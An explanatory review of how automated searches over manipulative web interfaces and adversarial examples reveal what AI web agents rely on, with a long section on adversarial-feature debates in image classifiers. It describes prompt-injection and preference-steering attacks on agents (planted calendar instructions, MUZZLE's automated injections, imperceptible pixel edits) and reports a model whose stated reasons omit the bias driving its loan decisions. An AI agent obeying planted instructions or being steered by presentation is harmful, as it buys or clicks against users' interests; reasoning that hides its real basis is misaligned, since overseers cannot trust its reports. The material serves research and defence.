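# Using automated search for manipulative interfaces to find what AI agents attend to

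## Web agents, manipulative interfaces and three meanings of "attends to"

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a user by reading web pages and scrolling, clicking and typing on them. People already use these agents to shop, book hotels and fill in forms, so software now makes many small decisions about what to buy, and it is not obvious what those decisions are based on. One way to find out is to change a page and see whether the agent's choice changes. An automated search does this repeatedly, proposing a change, measuring its effect on the agent and keeping it if it works. The changes it keeps may show which features of a page the agent relies on.

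A single hand-made change that has no bearing on an item's quality can make web agents click it more often. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026), Yu, Yu and colleagues saved copies of five real pages (laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, two hotel listings and a news page) and asked agents to find the best item on each. They then restyled only the first item. On the Amazon page, that was a basic HP laptop with 4 GB of memory, and its text and photograph stayed the same. Averaged over the five pages, an orange background raised the share of runs in which GLM-4.1V, an openly available model with 9 billion parameters, clicked the first item from 28% to 66%. For OpenAI's computer-use agent, the share rose from 36% to 50%.

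Yu and colleagues tried 48 such restylings, so a couple would look significant by chance. The overall p-value for orange is 0.0008, which is still significant at the 0.05 level after a correction for 48 tests. Green had a larger effect on GLM-4.1V, drawing 77% of its clicks, but was not significant overall. One shade of purple cut GLM-4.1V's clicks to 6% and raised those of OpenAI's agent to about 44%. Bright colours therefore don't attract agents consistently, and testing which features matter is much better than guessing.

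### What the agent receives and what it returns

Most of these agents run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the page, reasons about its progress on the task and issues an action. The action changes the page, and the loop starts again.

The observation can contain a screenshot, the page's structure as text, or both. The text may be the page's code or its accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers also supply to screen readers. Some systems draw numbered marks over the clickable elements in the screenshot, so that the model can answer with a number instead of working out where a button is. In the test environment of *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), every observation also includes the user's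 task, the chat history, the addresses of the open pages and which tab is in front. The model replies in text. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested saw one screenful at a time, wrote a short thought, and then gave an action such as a scroll or a click at particular pixel coordinates.

These details determine which changes to a page can have any effect. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited page text to contradict the screenshot. In one case, the screenshot shows a control reading "Reservations", but the edited text gives it as "Budget Truck". From the screenshot alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read such values correctly 93% of the time. Given both sources, it followed the false text in 51% of the cases it could read correctly from the screenshot alone. Across seven models, that share ranged from 30% to 75%. Human annotators given both sources followed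 the text 3% of the time.

The format of the reply also affects what an agent follows. Zhang and colleagues kept one model fixed and changed only how it had to name its target. It followed the false text in 11% of cases when it answered with coordinates, 64% with an element's identifier, 90% with the element's position in a list and 98% with its text label. An agent may therefore ignore a colour because of its output format, so tests of a model's preferences need to hold that format fixed.

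### Dark patterns and adversarial examples

A manipulative interface is a page whose presentation moves a choice away from what the user asked for or would want. The familiar kind is the dark pattern, which designers aimed at people long before there were agents to steer. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, give the example of someone who orders flowers in a hurry and finds afterwards that the site had pre-selected the most expensive bouquet and premium shipping. Their tests cover six types:

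- Sneaking: the site adds costs, products or commitments without asking, as with the bouquet.
- Urgency: countdown timers and low-stock messages hurry the decision.
- Misdirection: colours, button sizes, guilt-inducing wording or trick questions push one option and obscure the rest.
- Social proof: testimonials, activity messages and user counts, sometimes invented, make an item look popular.
- Obstruction: the site makes the choice it dislikes laborious, for instance with easy sign-up and difficult cancellation.
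- Forced action: an unwanted step, such as opening an account, appears to be a condition of the wanted one.

On their generated test sites these patterns steered agents in roughly 60% to 79% of tasks, depending on the agent, against 31% for people.

Cuvin and colleagues count something as a dark pattern only if it is deceptive, intentional and part of the interface itself. A search loop has no intentions, so a page it finds by trial and error can fail to meet this definition and still affect an agent in the same way. This is a reason to prefer the broader term "manipulative interface". Whether the orange background is manipulative depends on how it affects the user. It is manipulative if it draws the agent away from a better laptop. If the two laptops are equally good, it does little harm, though the agent still based its choice on something irrelevant.

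The idea of learning about a model from inputs built to mislead it comes from image classification. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by optimization until a model gives a wrong output, or an output the attacker chose. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. The alteration is typically too slight for a person to notice, so two photographs that look the same get different labels. One theory holds that such alterations exploit patterns that do predict the right label in ordinary data, which would make them evidence about what the classifier uses. Changes to a web page are usually noticeable. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that restages product photographs while keeping the product the same. The paper stresses that these edits are plain to see, and it reports tests on people as well.

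### Attention weights, mentions and reliance

Summing up the orange result as "the agent attends to colour" can mean three things, which researchers measure in different ways.

"Attends to" may refer to attention weights, which are numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (word fragments, or small patches of an image). To process one token, it takes a weighted mix of others. Token i receives the sum over j of α_ij · x_j · W, where α_ij is the attention weight on token j, x_j is that token's current vector, and W is a matrix fixed in training. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they look like shares of a whole, and researchers often draw them over an image as a heat map. A model computes many such sets of weights in every layer.

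"Attends to" may instead mean that the feature appears in the visible reasoning, the text a model writes before acting. Or it may mean reliance, the feature's causal effect on how often the agent picks the item when the rest of the page stays the same.

reliance = P(agent picks the item, feature present) − P(agent picks the item, feature absent)

For GLM-4.1V and the orange background this is 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38.

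The three meanings can disagree in a single case. *Beyond Correlation* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two networks can have identical attention weights and still differ in how strongly an input affects the output. For example, suppose a laptop listing consists of two tokens, the price with vector (1, 0) and the backdrop with vector (0, 1). Two networks each put an attention weight of ½ on both tokens, which gives the mix (½, ½), and score the laptop by taking the dot product of this mix with a readout vector. The first network's readout is (1, 0), so its score is ½, and setting the backdrop to zero doesn't change it. The second network's readout is (0, 1), so its score is also ½, but setting the backdrop to zero lowers it to 0, while the price has no effect. Now suppose the second network writes a sentence praising the price before it chooses. Its attention weights are equal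 on price and backdrop, its reasoning mentions only the price, and its choice depends only on the backdrop.

Large models have the same gaps. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image patches, mostly in the background, that get high attention weights whatever word the model is processing. Blocking these patches hardly changed performance, whereas blocking the same number of random patches reduced it a good deal. This is possible because what a token passes on is its weight times its transformed content. Kang and colleagues measured the size of that product and found it was far smaller for these patches than for others.

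Models can also attend to the right place without relying on what is there. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 failures of the model LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object is in a picture. In about 15% of them, attention was concentrated on the right object, such as a chair, but the model answered that there was none. *Agent-ScanKit* (2025) describes some screen-operating agents that kept attending to a button's location, and clicking there, after the researchers had masked the button. The masking shows that these agents did not need to see the button, although a heat map of their attention would suggest that they were looking at it.

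Attention maps can still help to locate relevant information. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models often concentrate on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this evidence for the model improves its answers. But the maps do not establish whether the model used the information, so *FaithEyes* (2026) treats attention as "only a correlational proxy for reliance".

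How often an agent mentions an item in its reasoning doesn't always track how often it clicks the item. When the orange background raised GLM-4.1V's clicks from 28% to 66%, the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned the item fell from 41% to 35%. When Yu and colleagues moved the item into the page header, the same model mentioned it in 92% of runs and clicked it in 14%. Mentions are a loose measure, though, because the prompt told agents to begin each thought by listing the items on the screen. A mention may mean only that the agent included the item in that list.

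Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use a stricter test, in which a feature counts as mentioned only if the model cites it as a reason. They had language models act as loan officers and changed one sentence of an application, about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it rejected the first version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the second, arguing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues call a feature an unverbalized bias when its effect on decisions is statistically significant and the model cites it in no more than 30% of such responses.

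Sometimes the visible reasoning is accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to name the source of each answer, and when GPT-5.4 followed the page text, it never named the screenshot as the source. But checking this required the edited page, because the reasoning alone couldn't show whether it was accurate.

An automated search measures reliance directly, because it scores each edit by the agent's choice. It doesn't require access to the model's internals or depend on what the model reports about itself. It does need controls, because any edit may affect the model slightly, regardless of what the edit depicts. To control for this when measuring reliance on words pasted into a picture, *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) subtracts the error rate when the word names an object in the picture from the error rate when it names an absent one. A search also tends to change several things at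 once, and the result then measures the agent's reliance on all of them together.

### Presentation and planted instructions

Web agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in content the agent will read, and the agent follows it instead of doing the user's task. These failures are more dramatic but reveal less about how agents choose. One attack in *It's a TRAP!* uses the location field of a calendar event. When the user asks for the event's details, the agent reads the field and may then follow a malicious link. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing attacks on agents, also distinguishes instructions embedded in a page from manipulation through deceptive interface design.

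If a search can add text, it might find a line telling the agent to buy the HP laptop. The agent might well obey, and the search would record a large effect. But the same line would also work for another laptop, or a kettle, if the product name were changed. The result would therefore show mainly that the model follows instructions in the text it reads, and little about which laptop features affect its choice. This explanation doesn't apply to an orange background, which contains no instruction.

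Automating the search does not solve this problem. Syros and colleagues built a fully automated system that ranks the elements of a page by how prominent they were in the agent's own run, uses the ranking to choose where to plant instructions, and refines the instructions after each failure. The 44 attacks it found are useful to anyone defending an agent and give some idea of which parts of a page the agent reads, but they are poor evidence about its preferences. A search meant to study preferences therefore needs limits on what it may alter, and those limits must rule out planted commands.

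Those limits are hard to draw cleanly. Some text is both evidence and instruction, and Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents fall for social proof and obstruction partly because they are so inclined to follow instructions. Presentation is also hard to separate from substance, and Cherep and colleagues concede that the boundary "can be fuzzy". They told their image editor to leave the house itself unchanged, but it added patios and pools to the photographs. A sensible buyer would pay more for those, so an agent that prefers the house with the pool has not clearly made a mistake.

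Even with sensible limits, a successful search may reveal features that an agent uses generally, or only a trick that works on one page. It is also unclear how such findings relate to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, since attention weights alone cannot show what a model relies on. Nor is it clear whether the features that influence agents also influence people. Yu and colleagues compared their results with published research on human browsing and found a partial match. Large, colourful and early items draw people too, but blurring an item's whole card, including its text, hurt the agents more than the researchers would expect it to hurt a person.

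## What adversarial examples revealed about image classifiers

Since 2019, researchers have debated whether an alteration that fools an image classifier reveals a feature the model uses generally or only a flaw that one attack happened to hit. Most earlier explanations treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued instead that attacks reverse faint patterns that do predict the right label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over an invisible texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

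### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a classifier with two classes, such as cats and dogs, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over ordinary images, so the condition means that f tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, δ, to each image. That is, for some γ above zero,

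E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The changes an attacker may make to an image are usually limited to a fixed size, small enough for a person to miss. A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label in unaltered images, but these changes can stop it from doing so.

Suppose ear shape and a faint texture are equally useful, each with an average y · f(x) of 0.8. The permitted changes can lower the average for ear shape by at most 0.1, to 0.7, so that feature is robust. The same changes can lower the average for the texture by 2, to −1.2, so an attacker can make the texture point to the wrong class. Ordinary training treats the two features alike because only the original average affects accuracy on ordinary images.

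Adversarial training distinguishes features that an attacker can reverse from those an attacker can't. It makes the most damaging permitted change to each image before the network trains on it, so reversible features no longer help. Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a standard network called ResNet-50. The ordinary network classified 95.25% of normal test images correctly and none under attack. The adversarially trained network classified 90.83% of normal images correctly and 70.90% under the same attack.

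### Two altered training sets

To test their theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images and kept the ordinary training method. They built one set, which they called "robustified", to hold only the features a robust network uses. For each training image, they recorded the numbers in the adversarially trained network's last layer before the output. They then took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same numbers. They gave the adjusted image the original training image's label. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, whatever remained of it could not help a classifier predict the label.

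A new network trained normally on these images scored 85.40% on normal test images and 21.85% under the attack that had reduced the ordinary network to zero. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another set of images in the same way from an ordinary network's numbers. A network trained on that set scored 87.68% on normal images and again zero under attack.

The robustified set suggests that part of the weakness comes from the data, but training on it closes only some of the gap. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a different kind of attack. At one attack strength, the network trained on robustified images scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained one scored 61.6%. They found that the first network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue this happened because robust features are partly made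 up of non-robust ones, so a training set cannot easily contain one without the other.

The second kind of training set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would output that class, and then used that class as the label. A photograph that still looks like a cat might therefore be labelled "deer". In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they shifted every class to the next label, so every cat was labelled "deer". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

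| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Crawford and colleagues later got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

These results are stronger evidence than those from the robustified set. Robustified images differ from the originals in many ways, any of which could have made the network more robust. In the mislabelled sets, the small alteration is almost the only thing that connects an image with its label. If the alterations were noise that happened to fool one network, a second network could learn to recognise that noise, but this would not help it classify normal photographs, which don't contain it. The second network did learn to classify normal photographs, so the alterations must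 contain patterns that also occur in those photographs.

The fixed rule also deals with a possible leak. An attack aimed at "deer" may make the picture's robust features very slightly more deer-like, and when the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from even this trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak by training a simple classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set, so robust features explain some of that result. After training on the fixed-rule set it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Under the fixed rule, a network that learns from visible shapes learns to label cats "deer" and then gets normal cats wrong, so visible shapes can only have lowered the 43.7% score.

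Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that labels produced by a trained network pass on what that network has learned. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test, although nobody had altered the images. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that features pass from one network to the other, but argued that this could not produce a working classifier unless the features worked on normal images. In their example, a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which is often correct,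 so a mistake can be informative even when no attacker caused it.

The result also extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue images, the network trained on altered, mislabelled examples scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing. But they used random labels, so some of that score may come from the leak that Goh measured.

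### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no usable feature. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still give the right answer. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as a standard attack (99.6%). But they produced the attacker's chosen label in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment, training on these alterations gave 2.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with 23.7% for training on standard alterations.

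A classifier can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern to exploit. Nakkiran trained a network to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple brightness rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), but changes of 0.01 fooled the network because it had also fitted the wrong labels. When Nakkiran stopped training early, the network was robust.

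The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nakkiran accepts that standard attacks exploit real features, and writes that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, and say they never meant to deny it. They also point out that Nakkiran's alterations don't transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing from them, which supports a link between transfer and useful features. Ilyas and colleagues had found such a link across five network designs. The better a design learned from the fixed-rule set, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled it.

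To estimate how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful alteration moved the combined output of four other networks with the same design but different random starts. They divided this by the typical distance between real images of the two classes, so a value near 0 means the alteration affects only the network under attack. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 51.4% of the successful alterations scored below 0.05. At 8/255, 0.1% did. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of images altered by Nakkiran's method returned to their correct label, while 95.1% of images from a standard attack kept the wrong one. Crawford and colleagues concede that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

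In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a network that learns from labelled images, but dispute that the features are useful more generally. They extracted non-robust features from such a network and used them to train networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches of an image or removing noise. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same training method achieves with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same.

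Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a good objection to treating the features as basic properties of the images, but it matters less for web agents, because a search should find whatever shortcuts an agent relies on. The result also means that agreement between models trained in similar ways is weaker evidence than it looks.

Robust and non-robust features may also overlap in the image. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained classifiers on mislabelled sets and tested them on robustified images. If non-robust features had nothing to do with visible ones, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing, and those trained with the fixed rule should have done worse. On robustified CIFAR-10 images, the fixed-rule classifier mostly scored between 11% and 14%, slightly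 above the 10% for guessing. The margin was larger on a second set of images. Springer and colleagues suggest that some non-robust features are small parts of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers.

### The superposition account

Another explanation is that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

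Suppose a network with two dimensions stores "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0, 1) and "ship" as (−0.6, 0.8). It multiplies each direction by the amount of evidence for that feature, adds up the results, and scores each class by the dot product of this sum with the class's direction. An image with cat evidence of 0.5, dog evidence of 0.4 and no ship evidence gives the sum (0.5, 0.4), so "cat" scores 0.5, "dog" scores 0.4, and the network outputs "cat". If an attacker adds ship evidence of 0.1, the sum becomes (0.5 − 0.06, 0.4 + 0.08), or (0.44, 0.48), and the network outputs "dog", even though the evidence for cats and dogs hasn't changed and "ship" itself scores only 0.12. With a third dimension, the network could have stored "ship" at right angles to the other two, and "cat" would still have scored highest.

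In general, if feature i has direction v_i (of length 1) and evidence a_i, the score for feature j is

a_j + sum over the other features i of a_i (v_i · v_j)

Interference is the sum of the contributions from unrelated features. It is usually small because an ordinary image contains few of the features a network can represent. An attacker can increase it by slightly activating many unrelated features so that their small contributions all push in the same direction.

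Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They increased superposition by making features rarer in the training data, which leads a network to pack more of them into the same space. Vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

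Gorton and Lewis then examined versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, that had undergone different strengths of adversarial training. No method directly measures superposition in a network like this, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which suggests that these had less superposition. Images from a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images in the last layer they examined, although a simpler attack made almost no difference there. Both findings fit the idea that superposition makes classifiers vulnerable to attack. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and test the effect on robustness, so they could not show how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

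Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict the attacks. In small networks, they calculated the most effective alteration from the feature directions and compared it with the one a standard attack found. The two had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

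The same pattern appeared in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When the layer before the output had only two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes it did not target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

The results also complicate the link between transfer and useful features, because an attack can work on many models that share the same interference. In the small networks, only 5% of attacks transferred when the training features were unrelated to one another, but 98% transferred when strong correlations in the data led different networks to arrange their features alike.

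The difference between these accounts affects how to interpret a successful alteration. If the alteration reverses a non-robust feature, the classifier uses that feature on normal images too. In the ship example, adding ship evidence changes the choice between cat and dog, but ships play almost no part in how the network separates normal cats from normal dogs. Reliance measured on the altered image would be positive in both cases. The accounts are compatible, though, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled training sets work because attacks activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

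### Four tests for a finding about interfaces

Suppose a search ends with an orange background, and a researcher claims that the agent relies on it. The work on image classifiers suggests four tests for such a claim:

- **Adding:** giving an item the feature makes the agent choose it more often.
- **Removing:** taking the feature away again undoes the change.
- **Transfer:** the feature has a similar effect on other models.
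- **Prediction:** on pages that nobody has altered, the agent chooses items with the feature more often than comparable items without it.

Every adversarial attack tests a feature by adding it to an input and checking whether the output changes. Passing this test shows little, since Nakkiran's bugs passed it 98.6% of the time. The test is harder to pass when the feature is added to images it did not come from. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unaltered photographs that an ordinary classifier gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. They copied the fine detail of these photographs onto others that both classifiers got right. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so detail that misled the ordinary classifier in one photograph rarely did so in another. Researchers should therefore test a feature by adding it to pages that were not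 used in the search.

*Natural Jammers* also offers a precedent for testing a feature by removing it. Filtering out the fine detail corrected the classifier's answer on 31.8% of the misclassified photographs. But the ordinary classifier had got all of these photographs wrong, so any disturbance could only raise its score on them. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the photographs out of the misclassified group and a similar number of new ones into it. An agent that is nearly indifferent between two laptops could similarly switch its choice after any edit. A fair test therefore compares removing the feature with making another edit of similar size that leaves the feature in place.

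Transfer has the most direct precedents, in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Crawford and colleagues. It helps rule out quirks of a single network, but not interference that several models share. Transfer shows how widely a finding applies, so a finding that fails to transfer may still be true of the agent in the original search. For example, the shade of purple that cut GLM-4.1V's clicks raised those of OpenAI's agent, and both effects may be real.

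The mislabelled training sets are the nearest precedent for the prediction test, because patterns found by attacking one network also classified unaltered images. Those patterns predicted the correct label, however, whereas a test on web pages would measure whether a feature predicts the agent's choice. Of the four tests, this one best separates features that an agent ordinarily uses from accidents like the ship. Its results are easy to misread because features occur together on real pages. A prominent item may also have the best reviews, and the agent may be choosing it for those. Adding the feature alone can show whether it affects the choice, so a convincing case needs both tests.

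### Where the analogy weakens

The definition of a robust feature depends on a set of permitted changes too small to alter the right label. Web pages have no agreed set of such changes, because the edits are visible and the line between presentation and product is unclear. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small pixel changes are only a tiny part of the changes that models should withstand. One advantage of visible changes is that people can name them, as in "orange background", and test them on another page, whereas the patterns in the mislabelled images look like noise.

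The definition of a useful feature also requires a correct label, y, and many choices on the web have none. If a user asks for a good laptop, several may do equally well. Researchers can replace y with the agent's choice and measure what influences that choice, but this does not tell them whether it was a mistake. In some tasks, mistakes are clear. For example, if the user asks for a bouquet without extras and the agent pays for premium shipping, the agent has failed.

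Relying on a visible feature may also be reasonable. An agent cannot try out a laptop, so it may sensibly prefer one with many good reviews. Reviews help to predict quality on honest sites, but a dishonest seller can fake them. They therefore resemble a useful, non-robust feature, and an agent that ignored them would choose less well on honest sites. Mouton and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on eye scans. Ordinary networks scored 82.90% on normal scans, against 72.60% for adversarially trained ones. On blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded scans, the ordinary networks scored 27.72% and the adversarially trained ones 60.90%. If a search finds that an agent relies on reviews, a manipulator could exploit that reliance, but the developer should not necessarily remove it.

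The strongest experiment on image classifiers required training new networks from scratch on altered data, which outside researchers cannot do with a commercial web agent. The attacks on classifiers also used gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. Crawford and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks tend to favour real features over bugs once the permitted changes are large enough. A search based only on an agent's choices may find a different mixture of the two.

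## Setting up and running the search

Before starting a search, researchers have to settle which decision to study, which changes to allow, what will propose the changes, which model will judge them, how to score its choices and when to stop. Each of these affects how easily the search can find different features. The fullest example is *Visual Persuasion*, in which Cherep and colleagues searched for photo edits that would make vision-language models more likely to choose the item shown.

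### The decision and the allowed changes

Cherep and colleagues studied four decisions: which product to buy, which house to recommend, which job candidate to hire and which hotel to book. They used 100 images for each. The products came from 20 categories of an Amazon catalogue, the houses all had prices close to the average for their dataset, and the job candidates were synthetic. Each time, the evaluator saw two pictures and had to pick one.

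During the search, both pictures show the same item, so the evaluator can judge only the presentation. This lets the search detect very slight preferences, but it doesn't show how much they would matter in practice. An agent that gives price a lot of weight and lighting very little will still pick the better-lit of two identical chairs. The test by Yu and colleagues was closer to real shopping because the agent could choose other laptops on the page instead of the restyled one.

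The search in *Visual Persuasion* doesn't alter pixels directly. It rewrites an instruction to an image-editing model, for instance to put a chair on a terrace overlooking the sea, and the editor then produces the picture. This makes the changes fairly easy to describe, but the search can't find patterns that the editor is unable to draw. If x₀ is the original picture and x(p) is the picture that instruction p produces, the task is to

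maximize U(x(p)) subject to I(x(p), x₀) = 1

Here U is the picture's appeal to the evaluator, and I equals 1 when both pictures show the same item. Edits that keep I equal to 1 are called "identity-preserving". Without this condition, the search could replace a cheap chair with an expensive one, and the result would not show how presentation affects the evaluator.

A program could check after every edit that the item hasn't changed. Cherep and colleagues mostly relied on telling the editor to keep the item unchanged, and tested the results afterwards. They showed people sets of ten original pictures and ten final ones and asked them to match the pairs. Two people attempted each of the 400 pairs, and both got it wrong for only 11. Ten of those pairs showed job candidates, and the other showed a frying pan.

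The matching test can detect when the editor has swapped an item for a different one, but not when it has improved the item. None of the 11 failures was a house, but the editor added pools to some houses, and a house with an added pool is still easy to match with its original photograph. Some of the gains for houses may therefore come from real improvements.

Other researchers set different limits. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes a search that only adds harmless icons to a screen. Yu and colleagues allowed only styling changes and had people remove any that broke the page. Cuvin and colleagues worked with whole sites and included control pages without the dark patterns, to compare an agent's behaviour with and without them.

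### Three kinds of proposer

A proposer can calculate changes from the model's gradients, take them from a fixed list or get them from a language model.

In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) had agents choose one of five products in a mock web shop. They used gradients to adjust the pixels of one product's photograph to increase its share of the model's visual attention. The search could alter nothing else, and its changes had to be too small for most shoppers to notice. Across four openly available models, the agents chose the product in 83.7% of runs, up from 20.7% with the original photograph. When the search targeted the model's written output instead of its attention, they chose it in 61.1% of runs.

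Gradients indicate how to change every pixel at once, so the search can find effects that trial and error would almost certainly miss. But it requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. The pixel changes it finds are also close to noise. The experiment shows that altering a photograph can change an agent's choice without making the photograph look any different to a shopper, but it doesn't identify a feature, such as lighting, that a researcher could test on another product.

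A fixed list has the opposite strengths. Yu and colleagues tried 48 restylings from eight families, including fonts, card sizes and levels of blur. Each restyling changes one thing, so the difference in click rate directly measures how much the agent relies on it. They ran each one 50 times for every agent and page. That gives a click rate near 50% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small effects on a single page are easy to miss.

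The larger problem is that a list contains only the changes its designers thought of, usually applied one at a time. Yu and colleagues could not have found out, for example, whether a larger card makes an orange background more effective. Even with at most one restyling from each of the eight families, a page could have more than two million combinations.

Language models can propose combinations that nobody listed, and using them this way requires only the evaluator's answers. One of the winning instructions in *Visual Persuasion* put a wooden chair on a clifftop terrace at golden hour, with an infinity pool and olive trees. But language models tend to propose what they have learned people find attractive. Cherep and colleagues encouraged this by giving the proposer roles such as marketing expert and asking for substantial changes. A proposer like this is unlikely to try the shade of purple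 that GLM-4.1V avoided. A win for the terrace also doesn't show whether the sunset or the olive trees made the difference.

*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combined two of these approaches. A language model rewrote an item's description, using the agent's choices as the score, while gradients from publicly available image models guided slight changes to the item's picture. The method worked without access to the agent's weights because many vision-language models process images with similar components. It outperformed earlier attacks on all the models tested, including GPT-4.1. Its results are harder to use as evidence about which features the agent attends to, because a change in choice could come from the wording, the picture or both.

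### Scoring choices as a hidden utility

Cherep and colleagues assume that the evaluator's choices reflect a hidden utility, a number for how much a picture appeals to it. The larger the gap between two pictures, the more often the better one wins:

P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If an edited picture beats the original 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A gap of zero means each picture wins half the time.

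Gaps add up, which gives researchers a way to check the model. If the first edit beats the original 75% of the time and a second edit beats the first 75% of the time, the second edit's gap over the original should be about 2.20, which gives odds of 9 to 1 and a win rate of 90%. If it beat the original only 70% of the time, a single number per picture would not be enough to describe the evaluator's choices.

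The formula also shows why the same edit changes the agent's choices less when the items differ. Suppose an agent picks a poor laptop over a good one 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. An edit worth 1.10 triples the odds to 1 to 3, so the agent picks it 25% of the time. Between two identical laptops, the same edit would raise the share from 50% to 75%.

One weakness of this model is that it assumes a picture's utility doesn't depend on what surrounds it. An orange card may attract clicks because the other cards are white, and it might lose that advantage on a page full of orange cards. Comparisons between two pictures can miss this effect of context.

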